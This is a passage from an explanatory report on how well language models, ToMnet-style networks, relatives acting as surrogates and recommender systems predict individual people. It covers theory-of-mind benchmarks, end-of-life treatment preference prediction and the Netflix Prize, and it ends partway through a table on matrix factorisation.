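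Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, also required models to act on what others know. The model is a player in a room where people come and go and move objects between containers. It then learns who must name the contents of one container to win a point. It can tell another player something or ask for information, either of which loses it half a point, or it can pass without losing anything. It should tell its teammate if the teammate missed a switch, and pass if the teammate already knows.

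Ackerman tested 28 models. When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest did as well as people at judging what others knew, but none was clearly above chance at recognising that it had missed something itself and should ask. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task. When models answered without reasoning, extra changes of belief lowered their scores, while extra events that changed nobody's beliefs had little consistent effect, which is some evidence that the models were keeping track of beliefs. The human comparison involved only ten people, recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment, and Ackerman uses it mainly to show that the tasks are clear and possible.

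GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already have successors, so these results probably understate what the best current models can do.

### Predicting a partner and responding to it

Ackerman's game partly addresses a criticism of earlier tests by Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They argue that most benchmarks measure only prediction, and that we shouldn't assume, as we do with people, that a language model that can predict a partner will use the prediction.

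Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move, for example rock. A win is worth one point and a loss costs one. They measured literal ability by how often the model predicted the partner's move, and functional ability by regret,

Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is what the model earned in round t and r*ₜ is what the best response to that partner would have earned. A player who chooses at random loses an average of 1 point per round by this measure. The table gives regret per round, and also the regret that each player would have had if it had simply acted on its own predictions.

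| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple program that learns from a table of past moves | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 accurately predicted its partner's moves but hardly used those predictions when choosing its own. Even when Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, the partner's actual next move, the model's regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the simple program. The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, played very well while often mispredicting its partner, though its regret rose to 0.91 against a partner that used a tit-for-tat strategy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the mismatch between prediction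 and action a "knowing-doing gap".

One objection Riemer and colleagues consider is that mixing the three moves equally is sound play, since no opponent can exploit it. They answer that this protects against a perfect opponent but gives up easy wins against an imperfect one, and that most people and systems a model will encounter are imperfect. Another objection is that prediction is enough when a human will make the decision. They accept that such uses exist but point out that people often want a recommendation too. They also accept that further training would fix the problem in these games, but most services do not retrain a model for each user, so it has to adapt from the conversation.

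Newer models have weakened the empirical part of the case. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used an "inspection game", in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player. GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5, which rose to 27.8 when it had to predict the employer's choice before each move. Better prediction can't fully explain such gains, because a DeepSeek model improved from 18.0 to 25.1 even though its predictions were no better than chance. GPT-5 also outperformed people at rock, paper, scissors, adjusting to opponents at each of three levels of sophistication.

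Failing to act on a prediction is therefore not a fixed limitation of language models. The recommendation to measure prediction and action separately still stands, because DeepSeek-R1 shows that a model can play well without predicting well.

The distinction between literal and functional ability also differs from the one between generic mental-state reasoning and individual modelling. Llama 2 predicted "rock" from one partner's record, much as the waiter predicts soup from forty Fridays. It had modelled that partner in a very simple sense, but then failed to act on its prediction. A system that only has to predict someone's survey answers may not need functional ability.

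### What a high score implies about predicting individuals

A model could answer all the questions in these stories correctly by generic reasoning alone. Every competent reader should give the same answer about Sam. She, John, Mark and Bob have names but no histories, so exchanging any two of them would leave the correct answers unchanged, and a swap test would find no personal information. The coordination game gives each player a profession, but that requires only general knowledge of, for example, bakers.

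Generic reasoning still helps predict real people. If a meeting has moved and a colleague missed the message, the colleague will probably go to the old room. A model that fails to track who read the message will get this wrong, however much information it has about the colleague's character. A low score on false-belief tests therefore suggests that a model may predict people poorly when they have different information. Opinion surveys rarely involve that problem. They are hard to predict because the model has to identify how one respondent differs from the others, which false-belief tests do not measure.

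None of these studies tests the same models on both false-belief stories and held-out questions that real people have answered. Riemer and colleagues come closest, since they measure prediction and adaptation with the same partner, but that partner is a fixed rule. A direct test would score a few dozen models on stories like Kosinski's and on predicting how real people's answers differ from the average answer to each question, then check whether models that do better on one task also do better on the other.

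## ToMnet, a network that learns about agents in general and about one agent

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced ToMnet, a neural network that observes agents, simple computer programs that move around a simulated grid, and predicts what they will do next. ToMnet is much smaller and more specialised than a language model, but it has to learn both about agents in general and about each agent it meets. Rabinowitz and colleagues named each kind of knowledge and specified where the network holds it.

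The *general theory of mind* is in the network's weights, the numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every agent. It covers what the agents in the training population have in common. The *agent-specific theory of mind* is an embedding, a list of numbers that the network computes from one agent's behaviour, much as some recommender systems summarise a user's tastes. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the two to a prior and a posterior in Bayesian statistics, what an observer expects of an agent before and after seeing it act, though the comparison is slightly loose because the weights also determine how the network revises its expectations.

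In each round of training, ToMnet receives some past behaviour of one unlabelled agent and predicts what that agent will do on a new grid. The next round may feature a different agent, so the network does best if it learns how to learn about a new agent quickly, which researchers call meta-learning.

### The three parts of the network

ToMnet receives the whole grid and every move, but not the agent's program, rewards or identity. Three smaller networks process this information.

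1. **Character net.** Its input is the agent's past episodes. It turns each episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together, which gives the character embedding, e_char.
2. **Mental state net.** Its input is what the agent has done so far in the current episode, together with e_char. Its output is a second embedding, e_mental.
3. **Prediction net.** Its input is the current state of the grid and both embeddings. Its output is a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the agent will end up taking each object, and a map of the squares it is likely to visit.

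The character embedding carries over from past episodes, while the mental state embedding describes only the current one. This resembles Conway and colleagues' distinction between a mind and a mental state. The embeddings' names describe what the designers intended, but training rewards correct predictions and does not force the mental state net to represent beliefs.

### What one observation is worth

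The first experiment used agents without goals. Each agent chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with its own fixed probabilities, regardless of what was on the grid. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities. Its parameter, α, controls how evenly an agent spreads its choices. When α is 0.01, almost every agent has one action that it nearly always takes, and when α is 3, most agents mix all five.

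An ideal observer who knows α predicts as if it had already seen the agent take each action α times. If the agent has then taken the same action on all n occasions, the probability that it will do so again is

(α + n) ÷ (5α + n).

| Times seen, always the same action | α = 0.01 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

Before any observation, the prediction is the same for both populations. A single observation then makes the prediction nearly certain in one population and barely changes it in the other, where it would take 300 repetitions in a row to reach 0.96. The value of observing an individual once therefore depends on how consistent individuals are and how much they differ from each other. If every agent always went left, the prior would already predict that, and watching one of them would add nothing.

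Rabinowitz and colleagues trained separate ToMnets on populations with different values of α, using 1,000 agents for each. The networks' predictions closely followed the ideal observer's, although nobody had given them the formula. Each network also predicted new agents from its own population better than it predicted agents from another. This is expected because an observer used to the consistent agents would give an agent from the other population a 0.96 probability of repeating an action, when the average probability in that population is 0.25.

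A ToMnet trained on both populations together learned to infer which kind of agent it was observing. Suppose half the agents come from each population. After one move, the ideal predicted probability that the agent will repeat it is 0.61, halfway between 0.96 for the consistent agents and 0.25 for the others. If the agent does repeat it, the probability that it is a consistent agent rises from 50% to 79%, and the predicted probability that it will make the same move a third time is 0.84. If it makes a different move, the probability that it is a consistent agent falls to 5%.

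### Learning what an agent wants

In later experiments the agents had goals. Each grid contained four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one. Given a record of an agent going to an object on one grid, ToMnet could predict where that agent would go on another. Even with no past behaviour, it could predict some moves. For example, it could predict that an agent walled in with a single object would take it, because the situation determines that move, as it does when someone runs from a bear.

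Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the agents a much larger penalty for every step, and these agents generally went to whichever object was nearest. An agent's choice of object is stronger evidence of a preference when reaching that object incurs a larger penalty. If an agent had made a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the orange object from anywhere on a new grid. For an agent that had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted that it would usually take something nearby again.

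A harder experiment used agents that were neural networks. Some were blind, some could see the squares around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The table gives ToMnet's average loss on agents it was not trained on. For the next action, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that ToMnet gave to the action the agent took, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to five actions would give a loss of ln 5, or 1.61. The loss for objects is the sum of similar terms for each object.

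| Information used besides the current grid | Loss, next action | Loss, objects taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Current episode | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Past episodes | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, but with character embeddings shuffled among agents | 1.69 | 0.78 |

The first row is a baseline that uses the situation but no information about the individual agent. Adding both kinds of information about the agent raised the typical probability of the correct action from about 0.33 to 0.48. Past episodes were especially useful for predicting which object an agent would take, because they revealed its preference.

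Shuffling the embeddings amounts to a swap test, and it made the network's predictions of the next action slightly worse than uniform guessing. The network was therefore relying heavily on information about the particular agent. But the size of the drop doesn't measure how well the network had modelled that agent, because relying too much on the wrong description can also make predictions worse. The improvement over the first row is a better guide.

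ToMnet also picked up a difference that its designers had not noticed. When they limited how much information the character embedding could hold, the agents with sight but no memory fell into two clusters, one that explored clockwise and one that explored anticlockwise.

### Agents with false beliefs

For the false-belief experiments, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that had memory but could see only a 5-by-5 block of squares around themselves. An agent had to reach a star before going to its preferred object. One time in ten, the other objects changed places as it arrived at the star. An agent too far away to see this at first carried on as if nothing had moved.

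The researchers then built a grid version of the Sally-Anne test, in which the agent sees its preferred object, leaves it to reach the star, and may or may not see the objects change places. ToMnet always receives the full grid, so it has to distinguish where the object is from where the agent last saw it. The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location if the change happened within its view, but its next move was unaffected if the change happened out of view. ToMnet predicted both results. Its predictions were less sharp across a wider range of grids, and it wrongly predicted that agents would react somewhat to changes they could not have seen.

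This test requires more knowledge of the individual than the original, because ToMnet has to learn from four past episodes which object the agent prefers. In another version, agents differed in how far they could see, and ToMnet had to infer that from past behaviour as well. It correctly predicted that agents with a wider view would react to more distant changes. Its embeddings clearly separated blind agents from those with a 3-by-3 view, but hardly separated agents with a 7-by-7 view from those with a 9-by-9 view, probably because they behaved similarly.

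Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' movements. ToMnet learned that agents with narrower fields of view were more often mistaken. The researchers doubt that this method would scale as it stands, because it needs reported beliefs to train on, and people reveal their beliefs much less fully than these agents do.

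In a paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin argue that ToMnet has only learned patterns of movement and does not reason about beliefs. They built a related network, ToMnet-N, without a mental state net. It predicted agents' paths accurately, including in a false-belief test. They attribute this to the network recognising patterns from its training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios.

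When Rabinowitz and colleagues removed every change of place from ToMnet's training, its predictions in the false-belief tests showed the same pattern, so the simplest version of this explanation, that ToMnet copied the answers from similar training examples, can't be right. It might still have learned a rule such as "agents react to what is near them", which would produce much of the result without representing anyone's beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute little of the result to the architecture and conclude that observing competent agents with limited views was enough to produce it.

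### Where the predictions fail

ToMnet's test agents were new, but they closely resembled the agents it had trained on. In the experiment with blind and sighted agents, the training and test groups contained the same three kinds of agent with the same four preferences. The researchers created the different preferences by relabelling the objects' colours. The character net's task was therefore largely to identify which of twelve types an agent belonged to. People differ in many more ways, and an observer rarely has a training population that covers them all. ToMnet also observed its agents perfectly, on small grids, without having to interact with them.

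Two tests modelled on experiments with infants used less familiar situations. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tested ToMnet-G, an extended version of ToMnet, on animations of an agent followed by an expected and a surprising continuation. ToMnet-G rated the surprising one as more surprising 90% of the time on familiar types of scene, close to the 91% for individual people. On types left out of its training, it scored 65%, where chance is 50%. A Bayesian model with built-in physics and planning scored 94%. In some scenes the agent always avoided the object behind the harder obstacle, and ToMnet-G had learned to rely on that cue instead of inferring what the agent preferred.

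*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2021) tests whether networks link a preference to one particular agent. An agent chooses the same object over another in eight scenes. An observer should be surprised if that agent then chooses the other object, but has no reason to be if a new agent does. Three networks inspired by ToMnet scored between 48% and 50%, no better than guessing. They usually predicted that any agent would go to the nearer object.

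The eight scenes did contain enough information. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, scored 99.2% on the same task with a model that keeps a separate Dirichlet distribution over preferences for each agent. This is the calculation from the random-agent experiment, applied to objects instead of moves. But the researchers had to specify in advance how the grid works and how agents plan.

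ToMnet also needs a great deal of data to acquire its general knowledge. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, cited in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), points out that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Once ToMnet has this general theory of mind, however, it needs only a few episodes to predict what a new agent will do.

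### Later work, including on real people

ROTE, a more recent method, represents an agent with short programs (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*). A language model writes programs that could explain the agent's moves, and ROTE uses Bayes' rule to weight them by how well they fit. It predicted agents better than a network modelled on ToMnet, and its programs still worked when the agent moved to a new grid. It also predicted human players' next moves about as accurately as other people did. But the ten players were acting out assigned routines, such as patrolling the grid, so the main task was to recognise the routine, and knowledge of the player may have mattered little.

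Other systems use a model of their partner to choose their own actions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network like ToMnet that infers an unfamiliar partner's intentions in a cooking game by choosing from a fixed list. In *ToM2Vec* (2026), a language model represents its partner as lists of numbers instead of words. This improved its play in five settings, even with new partners, but training required access to a partner's written reasoning.

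Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that such models should keep learning from experience for as long as they run. ToMnet does this only in part, because its embeddings change with each new observation but its weights are fixed after training. Cuzzolin also proposes that a system with no evidence about someone should start by simulating how it would itself think. ToMnet instead starts from what it learned about the population it was trained on, which is safer when the observer is unusual.

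Chess offers a test with real people, because thousands of their games are public. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) started with Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating. They first trained it further on players with long records to make its shared weights more sensitive to individual differences. They then kept those weights fixed and fitted only an embedding for each new player. Their method, Maia4All, needed 20 games per player to improve on a general model. An earlier method needed about 5,000, which is more than 99% of players on the site Lichess have played.

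The improvement was small. Maia-2 predicted 51.5% of moves correctly, and Maia4All predicted 53.2% after 20 games and 53.7% after about 500. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, as players don't always make the same move in the same position. Yet from about 20 games, part of the same system could pick the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, though this was easier because the candidates were players from its training. Slight habits can identify a player over hundreds of positions, even if they rarely change the best guess about the next move.

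*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that counting correct moves ignores how a player's choices naturally vary. If the model's best guess is a move that one player chooses 60% of the time and another player always chooses, the two players look the same on this measure, even though the first chooses a different move the other 40% of the time. Tang and colleagues also reported perplexity, which depends on the probability the model gave to the move actually played. It fell from 4.53 to 4.30 after 20 games, roughly like going from 4.5 equally likely moves to 4.3. *Amadeus* (2026), which summarises this line of research, describes newer work that compares the distribution of a player's choices with the model's.

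## How well people predict their partners, relatives and patients

A husband or wife may have decades of evidence about one person, and hospitals rely on this knowledge. When a patient can no longer decide and has left no instructions, doctors in most US states ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this "substituted judgment". It is a form of what this report calls individual modelling, and researchers have measured how well surrogates do it.

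### Surrogates and treatment wishes

An unconscious patient can't confirm whether a surrogate's answer is right. Researchers therefore describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still make their own decisions, ask what treatment they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months doctors think recovery is unlikely. The person says whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate predicts that answer.

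Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates correctly predicted the patient's treatment preference about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin appointed under state rules, and pairs who had discussed treatment did no better than pairs who had not. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a similar median accuracy of 71%. However, it includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and another in which surrogates who had listened to the patient talk about values predicted better than those who had not.

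Patients asked the same question twice would sometimes give different answers, so not every mismatch is the surrogate's mistake. But the 68% accuracy figure also includes answers that a surrogate could have got right without knowing the patient.

### What the most common wish would have scored

The same three researchers tested this in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). They used opinion polls to derive a crude rule that is the same for every patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. When a scenario described the outlook only in words, the researchers applied the rule according to whether the words were hopeful. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time in the same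 scenarios.

Surrogates did better here than in the full review, probably because the comparison left out many unfamiliar scenarios. We therefore can't tell from it how often guessing the most common wish would have been right across the full set of scenarios behind the 68% figure. In the scenarios it included, that guess would have been right at least 78.5% of the time, because the rule makes the same prediction for every patient in a scenario, and no such prediction can be right more often than the most common answer.

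Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) had already reached the same result in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, four treatments and nine scenarios. In a follow-up, predictions based on the most common wishes were more accurate than surrogates' predictions, and adding facts such as age and gender did not change that. The most common wishes shifted towards refusing treatment over two years, so such predictions need updating.

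*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* allows a direct comparison. It reports how 200 patients and their surrogates responded to four choices in emergency stroke care, each involving tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. The last column is derived from the patients' own answers.

| Choice | Surrogates correct | Most common answer correct |
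|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| tPA or a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| tPA or an adaptive randomised trial | 49% | 58% |
| Average | 76.5% | 81.1% |

Five of the 200 patients would have refused tPA in the first scenario, and surrogates identified one of them. The study also reports kappa, a score that discounts agreement expected by chance:

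(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here means how often patients and surrogates would match if they were paired at random, with each group keeping its own proportions of yes and no. In the first scenario that is 95.1%, so 96% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.18. In the last scenario kappa is −0.02, so random pairs would have agreed just as often. Few people have discussed adaptive trials with their families, so end-of-life care may be a fairer test.

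### Projection

One source of error is projection, or assuming that others share one's own preferences. In the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, spouses were wrong about each other's treatment wishes 13% of the time in a scenario with cognitive impairment and 26% in one with physical pain. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses’ End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) reports that spouses projected their own preferences onto each other, in a similar pattern whether or not they had discussed the matter.

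Projection can also look like skill. If a share p of people want a treatment, and everyone predicts that a randomly chosen stranger wants the same as they do, the share of correct predictions is

p² + (1 − p)².

Swiss survey data give realistic values of p. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 or over whose partners had also taken part. Of these, 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they became incapacitated and were unlikely to recover, so projection onto a stranger would be right 90% of the time. Only 63.3% would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped in their current state of health, so projection would be right 54% of the time.

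Couples are more alike than strangers in age, background and often opinion, so projection, or assuming that the other person wants what you want, should be more accurate between partners than between strangers. When two spouses want the same thing, a correct prediction can't distinguish knowledge from projection. Only the cases where they differ are informative, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show how few of these there may be.

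In the study by Meier and colleagues, respondents predicted their partners' wishes about life-prolonging treatment less accurately than either shortcut would have. They were right 81.3% of the time, while guessing the most common wish would have been right 94.6% of the time. Most of the shortfall came from people who said they had no idea, since only 8.4% gave a wrong answer. The 81.3% therefore partly measures willingness to answer.

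### Confidence and familiarity

Partners also predict each other's tastes only moderately well. Stephen Hoch found in 1987 that people's predictions of their spouses' attitudes, interests and purchases correlated 0.51 with the spouses' own answers, compared with 0.08 for predictions about the average American consumer. In an earlier study of new product ideas, which Hoch also worked on, the correlation for spouses was 0.27. Couples have years of feedback that should improve such predictions, but *An information theory account of preference prediction accuracy* (2015) notes that their accuracy is often rather low.

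In *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, Lerouge and Warlop (2006) told participants what a target person thought of particular products, then asked for further predictions. Knowing the target well could make these predictions less accurate. Participants took in the new information and adjusted how much they projected their own preferences, so projection didn't explain the result. But when making predictions, they relied on older, less relevant knowledge of their partner. For instance, someone who has long thought of a partner as liking modern things might keep that view after hearing that the partner disliked three modern chairs, whereas a stranger would have only the feedback about the chairs to use.

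William Swann and Michael Gill reported in 1997 that people in longer relationships were more confident in their impressions of their partners but not more accurate. They suggested that people form a richer and more coherent picture of a partner over time, and that this picture makes them confident whether or not it is correct. However, couples in their data predicted each other's preferences for activities such as going to a bar or playing board games better than college roommates did (correlations of 0.57 for couples and 0.44 for roommates).

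People who felt sure they knew their partner's wishes predicted them slightly better. More than 80% of the Swiss respondents thought they knew these wishes "rather" or "very" well. On eleven questions about the end of life, such as how much it mattered to the partner to choose where to die, they matched the partner's exact answer on a four-point scale 5.1 times on average. After Meier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other differences, those who felt they knew the partner's wishes very well scored 0.66 points higher than those who said they knew little.

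### Empathic accuracy

Treatment wishes and tastes are fairly stable, but what a person thinks or feels during a conversation is more fleeting. The psychologist William Ickes studied the ability to infer these thoughts and feelings in another person and called it "empathic accuracy". The usual procedure for studying it has four steps.

1. Researchers film two people talking, often without telling them until afterwards.
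2. Each person watches the film alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down.
3. Each then watches again while the researchers stop the film at the other person's moments, and writes down what the other was thinking or feeling.
4. Independent raters compare each guess with the original and give 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same.

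The score is the percentage of available points. According to Ickes, strangers average about 20%, close friends and married couples average about 35%, and almost nobody scores above 60%. These figures can't be compared with the 68% for surrogates, because surrogates usually chose between two answers, while a guess about a passing thought could be almost anything.

Linda Stinson and Ickes compared male friends with male strangers in 1992 and found that the friends' advantage in inferring each other's thoughts came largely from knowing about each other's lives. The friends were better at inferring thoughts about events at another place or time. A stranger can work out from the situation that a question embarrassed someone, but guessing that it reminded him of last summer requires knowing him.

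### A personalised patient preference predictor

The surrogate studies led the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler to propose a patient preference predictor, an algorithm that would estimate a patient's wishes from those of demographically similar people. Critics objected that such a prediction would not reflect the patient's own values or reasons. To address this, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version called the P4, a language model that would be trained further on material by or about one patient, such as health records, emails, questionnaires and, with permission, social media posts. Doctors and relatives could consult it about treatment, how much the patient would want the family involved, and how certain the patient would be.

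Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman left in a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A demographic predictor might indicate that most young women like her would refuse it, while the P4 might indicate, based on what S had written, that she would accept it.

The 2024 paper reports that surrogates predict patients' wishes only slightly better than chance, and concludes that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would have to be only somewhat more accurate to be useful. But a P4 that was slightly more accurate than surrogates might still be no more accurate than assuming that each patient wants what patients most commonly want, which requires no personal data.

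The proposal drew more than a dozen published responses, and Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to them at length in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Georg Starke and Ralf Jox had warned that a language model might default to the most common view in its training data, even for a patient who held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem, since developers can control how strongly the personal material influences the model. A swap test would reveal the problem even if a high accuracy score hid it.

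A second dispute is about whether language models that predict well in other areas will also do so in medicine. The 2024 paper argues that because they can predict film ratings and survey answers, they should be able to predict treatment wishes. Critics reply that a model can predict one kind of thing well and be useless at another. Earp and colleagues agree that only experiments will settle this, but they also cite an accuracy of about 85% from simulations built on interviews. That figure, from Park and colleagues, is the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently people gave the same answers when retested, not the share of answers the simulations got right.

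Other objections would apply even to an accurate predictor. Starke and Jox hold that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding the reasons behind a preference. The 2024 paper answers that nobody requires relatives to understand those reasons. If a daughter correctly reports what her father said he wanted, doctors don't dismiss her report just because she can't explain why he wanted it. This reply works less well when the patient never stated the wish. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* stresses that a prediction, even one based on extensive personal data, is still an inference and not a preference that the patient considered and authorised for later use. Advance consent to a P4 would narrow this difference, because the patient would at least have authorised the method.

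*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's records contain relevant statements, a search tool could find them and show them word for word, and if they don't, a P4 has nothing reliable to work from. This is persuasive for clear statements, such as an email saying "never keep me alive like that". But the argument doesn't cover records in which many remarks each bear slightly on the decision and none settles it. A good surrogate is supposed to combine such evidence, and it is unknown whether a language model can do this for treatment decisions.

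### Tests against partners

Starke and Jox later helped build a predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025). The study used conventional machine learning, not a language model, to predict whether 1,811 Swiss people would want resuscitation. One model used demographic facts, a second used information likely to be in health records, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. According to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast episode about the study, partners were right about 58% of the time, and demographic facts were the strongest predictors.

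The data come from the same Swiss survey that Meier and colleagues used, so their figures give a rough baseline. Since 63.3% of their respondents wanted resuscitation, answering "yes" for everyone would have beaten the partners and come within about seven points of the best model. Meier and colleagues also found that 27.3% of respondents were wrong about their partner's wish. If 58% were right, the remaining 15% or so didn't know, and those who answered were right about 68% of the time. The two samples are not identical, but much of the models' lead over partners seems to come from always giving an answer.

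No study has compared how well language models and relatives predict the same patients' choices. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype of the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4). The nearest experiment, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 choices between pairs of cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. It predicted about 70% of new choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues add in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that accuracy of about 70% has come from data in which patients had similar preferences.

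## The Netflix Prize and later recommender systems

Relatives who predict a patient's wishes know the patient well, but they have seldom seen the patient face the decision in question. A recommender system, by contrast, has no information about the person's life, but it has a record of many similar choices by that person and of other people's reactions to the same item. The Netflix Prize, a public contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, shows how accurate predictions from such evidence can be.

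Netflix, then an online film rental company, released 100,480,507 ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered a million dollars to the first team to predict further ratings by the same customers 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. More than 50,000 contestants took part, and a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won.

### What contestants had to predict

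Netflix set aside each customer's last nine ratings, or fewer if the customer had rated few films, so contestants had to predict recent ratings from older ones. Koren (2009) explains in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that Netflix split these ratings at random into three sets. It published the "probe" set for practice, used the "quiz" set for a public leaderboard, and used the "test" set to award the prize. For the quiz and test sets, contestants could see who had rated which film and on what day, but not the number of stars.

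The Netflix Prize task was easier than recommending films. People choose what to watch and rate, so contestants rarely had to predict how someone would react to a film they would normally avoid.

The score was the root mean squared error (RMSE),

√(average of (actual rating − predicted rating)²).

Because of the squaring, one error of two stars counts as much as four errors of one star. Predicting each film's average rating for everyone, which is the item-mean baseline, gave an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz set, according to Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*. Cinematch scored 0.9514 and the winner 0.8554. The winner therefore removed

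1 − 0.8554² ÷ 1.0540² = 34%

of the squared error that film averages left, and Cinematch removed 19%. On the test set, which decided the prize, Cinematch scored 0.9525 and the winner 0.8567. Using the winner's test score in the calculation instead still gives 34%.

### Matrix factorisation

The winning entry blended hundreds of predictors. Feuerverger and colleagues judged that the most effective single technique was matrix factorisation, which builds a prediction in stages.

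The first stage is the average of all ratings, μ. Some films are better liked than others and some people rate more generously, so the second stage adds a film bias, bᵢ, and a user bias, bᵤ. In an example from Koren, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a critical user called Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less than the average user. Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

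A model that uses only biases ranks the films in the same order for every user. It predicts lower ratings for Joe than for other people, but it still puts *Titanic* half a star above the average film for him, as it does for everyone. Storing a separate correction for each pair of user and film would not help predict missing ratings, because each correction could be estimated only from that pair's own rating, and only about 1.2% of the 8.5 billion pairs have one.

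Matrix factorisation assumes that these corrections depend on a limited number of factors. Each film has a vector (a list of numbers), qᵢ, which describes how much of each factor it has. Each user has a vector, pᵤ, which describes how much that user likes each factor. The full prediction is

r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ,

where pᵤ · qᵢ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

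Suppose there are two factors, romance and quirkiness. *Titanic* has the vector (1.0, −0.5), and a quirky comedy with no bias of its own has (0, 1.5). Joe has (−0.6, 0.4), and Ann, who is as critical as Joe overall, has (0.7, −0.2). For Joe and *Titanic*, the product is (−0.6 × 1.0) + (0.4 × −0.5) = −0.8, which lowers his predicted rating from 3.9 to 3.1.

| Prediction | *Titanic* | Quirky comedy |
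|---|---|---|
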